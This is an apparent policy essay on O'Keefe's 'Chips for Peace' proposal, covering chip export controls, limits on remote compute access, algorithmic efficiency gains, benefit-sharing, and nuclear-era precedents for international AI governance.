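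The United States has not consistently refused to sell advanced chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell China the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips. The conditions listed in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* include showing that the total computing performance exported will not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States, and that no restricted military user will receive the chips. Sales near that limit would be very large. The conditions protect American supply and limit military use, but they do not require China to regulate frontier AI, which is what O'Keefe would want in exchange for chips.

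Chinese companies have also been able to use Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

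Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, and the rule also applies if a chip's use changes after delivery. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a license.

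This limit is far below the roughly 10,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot, so enforcement will depend on what data center operators know about their customers and are willing to report. The same rule removed the export classification for model weights, although O'Keefe wants export controls to cover the weights of high-risk models.

It is too early to see the results. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 months or more. That delay would hurt the company badly in a fast-moving market, but it would continue to release models.

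Moonshot's earlier progress is a problem for anyone who hopes to exclude China from the frontier. By July 2026 it had launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported that K3 approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. Yu also reported allegations that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. Either the controls leaked, as the hardware allegation implies, or a company can get close to the frontier with the chips still legally available to it.

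Distillation extracts a model's capabilities by training another model on its answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Nuclear technology has no real counterpart to this, since buying electricity from a reactor doesn't teach the buyer to enrich uranium. Distillation would also be a problem within Chips for Peace, because subsidized access to models would give every recipient answers to train on.

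China is the hardest country to exclude because it has its own chip industry and many skilled researchers. A smaller nonmember would have much less chipmaking capacity and expertise of its own, but it could still download the AI model Kimi K3.

### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Even perfectly enforced controls would weaken over time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a sixth as many in a year and a thirty-sixth as many in two.

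A Chinese company could rent 760 H100s, just within the new American limit. At 40 percent of their top speed, a typical figure for large training runs, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The table shows how long the company would need to train a model with that capability if it had the latest algorithms.

| Start of training | Operations needed | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
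| Now | 10^26 | 10.5 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days |

So a limit that makes the project hopeless today would barely slow it down in three years. The government could lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more customers who have ordinary purposes.

Monitoring by size of compute has the same problem. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover this model now but miss an equally capable one in about 15 months. Regulators could keep up only by cutting the threshold to a sixth of its level every year, which would cover more and more of the developers who O'Keefe expects would barely notice the rules. Regulators could still use his tests for dangerous capabilities on the developers they know about, but they would no longer find the others by monitoring the biggest users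 of cloud computing.

In Anthropic's *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Biden's reporting rule would not have covered these models had it survived. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders cannot safely infer the size of a training run from the quality of the model.

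These figures weaken an assumption behind the plans for chip control. In 2024, Belfield thought the largest training runs could grow from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations to 2 × 10^29 by 2030, which would put them out of reach of almost every company. If growth were steady, the largest runs would use roughly 10^27 operations in 2026. Other developers may be closer to that path than Anthropic, but Belfield says significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposed institutions "much less motivating".

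Supporters of chip controls can reply that efficiency gains help everyone. If the members have ten times as many chips as an outsider, they will still be ten times ahead after a sixfold gain, and they will discover new capabilities first, including the dangerous ones. This is right, and it allows a rough estimate of how long exclusion delays an outsider. With the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute, an outsider can match a capability the members have reached once efficiency has risen another tenfold, which takes about 15 months if efficiency rises sixfold each year. With a hundredth of the compute, it takes about 31 months. If efficiency only tripled each year, an outsider with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 months.

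The delay could be longer in practice. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a country short of chips will be slower to find better algorithms, though it can copy published ones immediately. It will also have trouble running its models on a large scale, which matters to a government that wants many thousands of AI agents working at the same time, but much less to a terrorist group that may need only one copy of a model.

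Under these assumptions, members of Chips for Peace would have a year or two after discovering a dangerous capability before someone outside the agreement had it too. They would have to spend that time on defenses, such as fixing vulnerable software or preparing vaccines, because refusing to sell chips would only delay the capability's spread.

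## Why would other states join, and would the bargain last?

Even a delay of a year or two depends on other countries' help, and many of them have reason to distrust the offer. On a podcast, Kevin Frazier asked O'Keefe whether his plan was just technological neocolonialism. Under the plan, the United States and its allies would keep the most powerful AI and promise everyone else a share of the benefits later.

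O'Keefe said he took the charge of injustice very seriously and had put benefit-sharing ahead of nonproliferation because of it. His main answer was that the present course is also unjust. Richer countries are on track to collect most of the gains from AI, while a catastrophe caused by their systems would hit everyone, including states less able to protect themselves. He thinks the fair solution is to restrict the rules to truly global risks and share the benefits generously. He conceded that the plan runs a "huge risk of being unjust" if the benefits are not shared generously.

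Frazier also pointed to a discouraging precedent, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for sharing revenue from deep-sea mining in international waters. Nobody has yet mined there, and he thinks few people expect any payments. O'Keefe replied that only one owner can have a lump of metal, whereas another copy of a model costs very little apart from the infrastructure to run it. That makes AI cheaper to share than minerals, but a country with the best model may want to keep it to itself because exclusive access brings money and power.

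O'Keefe's answer will mostly persuade governments that already believe frontier AI poses catastrophic risks. A government that doubts this would see the bargain as limiting its own industry in return for benefits that nobody has yet specified.

### A club of leading states

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) do not discuss O'Keefe, but they examine a similar bargain, which they call NPT+, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. A few leading states would keep advanced AI among themselves, agree on norms for its use, and compensate everyone else with economic help, perhaps including online access to models. They consider this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, but they expect it to split the world into "haves" and "have-nots". Sharing the gains would soften the split, but they see "probably no way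 to avoid a stratified international system". They point out that the cost of developing AI has already left small countries at the mercy of large ones, with or without a treaty.

On paper, O'Keefe's proposal is fairer than NPT+, which leaves the leading powers largely free to develop what they like. Chips for Peace requires them to regulate their own developers and accept outside review. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting limits on the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The major powers that gave up biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germ weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent. The Convention also has no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it. O'Keefe's rules are mainly for private companies, so this history casts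 most doubt on applying them to governments' own projects.

In the nuclear bargain, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the major powers also gave security guarantees to states that complied and threatened states that did not. A country that gave up a frontier AI program under Chips for Peace might receive models, computing capacity or money, but O'Keefe's proposal includes no guarantee of protection from a neighbor with better AI.

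### Why the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous nuclear work in stages. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could use its veto to protect itself from punishment for violations. American officials disagreed about the veto but did not consider concessions on the overall proposal, according to a history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

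In a RAND study that Hatz summarizes, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Soviet suspicion of American dominance. They infer that rivals will see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found other causes too, including Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, fairer terms might not have saved the plan.

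Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT fared better because by the 1960s each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the magazine Asterisk, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would look like.

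O'Keefe's proposed coalition can start without a rival's agreement because its core members are allies. They have to win over the states that could accept help from either side.

### When does joining pay?

Suppose, for illustration, that membership brings a country benefits worth 10 a year and costs it 4 in regulation and projects it has to give up. A rival power offers aid worth 5 with no conditions. The table shows the country's choice in this case and three variations.

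| Situation | Value inside, per year | Value outside, per year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 | Joins |
| Open-weight models improve the outside offer | 6 | 7 | Does not join |
| A member can leave with a data center worth 8 a year | 6 | 8 | Leaves |
| Members can cut off everything they supplied | 6 | 5 | Stays |

Open-weight models would make the agreement less attractive because a country could get them without accepting any rules. But it would still need chips to run them, so the members would keep some leverage as long as they controlled the chip supply.

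O'Keefe warns about the data center case. The temptation to leave would shrink as the chips aged. If the data center lost a third of its value each year and the country had no other offer, the country would gain about 17 over three years by leaving and 18 by staying. But if it could also collect the rival's 5, it would be better off outside the agreement in each of the first six years. A rival's offer can therefore lead existing members to leave.

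The country must also judge whether the benefits will arrive. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the suppliers will withhold them after it has taken on the burdens of membership, the expected benefits fall from 10 to 9. Membership is then worth 5, no more than the rival's offer.

### What nuclear assistance led to

Nuclear suppliers have faced this kind of defection. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, for which the United States provided heavy water, and India promised to use it peacefully. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. India would still have the reactor even if Canada stopped helping.

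Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), studied civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially when they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argues that the danger is overstated. He accepts that a nuclear power program gives a country technical capacity, but says it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

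Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they count different kinds of assistance. Fuhrmann includes many kinds, such as research reactors like India's, while Miller looks at power programs, which often need foreign fuel and parts for decades. Their findings suggest that help is safer when the recipient continues to depend on the supplier. For AI, that favors giving other states online access to models over giving them data centers or copies of the weights. But online access is also the kind of help most open to Frazier's charge of neocolonialism.

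### Would the leading states keep their promises?

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues cite O'Keefe's proposal as one way to give countries a reason to accept common safety standards, but they identify five problems that could affect any benefit-sharing program. One is coercion. A leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for an agreement that protects its lead. Or it could wait until another country's public services relied on its models, then threaten to cut off access.

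Benefit-sharing might also be unnecessary if the market spreads AI anyway. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, sending a million tokens (pieces of text) to a leading model and getting a million back cost about $18. That was about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast. As AI gets cheaper for everyone, a subsidy becomes a weaker incentive to join.

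Their third concern is that rich countries may not pay. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Sharing could also increase risk by giving more people dangerous capabilities and more developers a reason to race. Finally, governments may be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their security. Dennis and colleagues do not think these problems rule out benefit-sharing. They suggest starting with digital infrastructure and specialized tools for fields such as health and farming. Sharing these carries little risk, and governments could negotiate over the rest in the meantime.

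Such programs would make poorer countries better off but would not give them power over frontier AI. A government asked to abandon its own frontier program may want more, such as a vote on when the leading models are released or a copy of the weights. O'Keefe wants recipients to help shape the agreement, but his list of benefits includes nothing of this kind. Because shared power is harder to take back, it would make the leader's promise more believable, but it would also be harder for the leader to offer.

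Governments normally make promises credible through treaties, gradual steps and a record of keeping their word. These work because other states can later punish a government that breaks a promise. If AI gave one state such a large economic and military lead that nobody could punish it, that state could drop the agreement with few consequences. Other states might foresee this and refuse to give up their own programs. O'Keefe does not address the problem, and nobody has a convincing solution.

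Members might also simply lose interest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect companies in the leading states to press for permission to sell, and governments to overlook violations by friendly states. They also note that COCOM, O'Keefe's model for the early years, gave way to a weaker arrangement after the Cold War. If Chips for Peace prevented catastrophes, its restrictions might come to seem unnecessary.

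### What would the United States gain?

*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard Law School student's JOLT Digest commentary on O'Keefe's essay, supports the proposal but questions why the United States would share its most advanced technology, since poorer states might contribute nothing in return or even use the technology against it. The commentary answers that if the United States makes no offer, China may make one and build its own alliance.

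The same JOLT Digest commentary recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. Its reasoning is that admitting everyone could give adversaries sensitive knowledge, while excluding countries that later learn to make their own chips could produce rival blocs and a new cold war. The recommendation makes sense because export controls will not work on those countries for long. But it would also reward countries for building a chip industry, and the most obvious candidate for an invitation is China.

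Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more confrontational version of the bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain, block or delay adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support, an offer Amodei compares to Atoms for Peace. Eventually, the coalition's adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms.

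Amodei's plan includes benefit-sharing and nonproliferation, but countries would earn the benefits by supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, whereas under O'Keefe's plan they would earn them by regulating frontier AI. Amodei's plan would also look even more like the Baruch Plan to Beijing, because it explicitly aims for American and allied superiority. Amodei has a stake in the plan too, since his company competes with the Chinese developers who would lose access to chips.

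### What governments have offered so far

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to using chips as O'Keefe suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it covered the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide. A small group of close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes faced the tightest ones, and most others could import only limited quantities of chips. A government could raise its limit by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

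The rule combined nonproliferation with the beginnings of a bargain, but it did not require importing states to regulate frontier AI or the United States to share any benefits. The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation" (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). In March 2026, the US government withdrew a later draft chip rule, which was also an export control with no commitment to share benefits. Foreign governments deciding whether to rely on American terms had now seen the United States drop two versions in ten months.

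Advice to the Trump administration has treated sharing mainly as a way to compete. CNAS (2025) recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad so that other countries feel less need for their own frontier computing and prefer the United States as a partner. It also recommends safeguards on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia so that neither country overtakes the United States in compute. Recipients would benefit, but they might well conclude that the purpose was to keep them behind.

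In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group that brings together the United States and partners such as Japan and South Korea to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centers. It resembles the supplier group O'Keefe would start with. Its members want to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, which is part of nonproliferation, and to invest in one another's industries. They have not agreed on safety rules for frontier AI, and they have no duty to help poorer countries outside the group.

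China promises to share the benefits of AI and talks about governance, but it does not ask countries that join it to deny chips or models to anyone. Its 2023 initiative had "shared benefits" as one of three principles and included support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. For a country that mainly wants computing capacity, China's is the rival offer in the example above.

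The United States and China have also begun talks on AI. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither side gave details of common rules. The talks touch on safety but have produced no shared standards for developers, no program for sharing benefits and no agreement to keep dangerous models from other states.

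### Should China be a member?

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) go much further than talks, arguing that the two countries would do better to back a single leading laboratory together than to race. A joint laboratory would give China a stake in frontier AI development, which the benefits O'Keefe lists would not. It would also require the United States to share the capabilities that its export controls are meant to protect.

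O'Keefe leaves China's membership open. He observes that AI poses dangers to countries regardless of their political systems, and that China has shown some willingness to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the agreement would badly need China as a member if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips.

China has the most to gain from joining while it still needs foreign chips, but the members feel the least need to admit it then. Once China can make its own chips, the members would want it to join but could no longer offer chips as an incentive. They would have to persuade China that the spread of high-risk models endangers it too, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to agree in the 1960s that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered them both.
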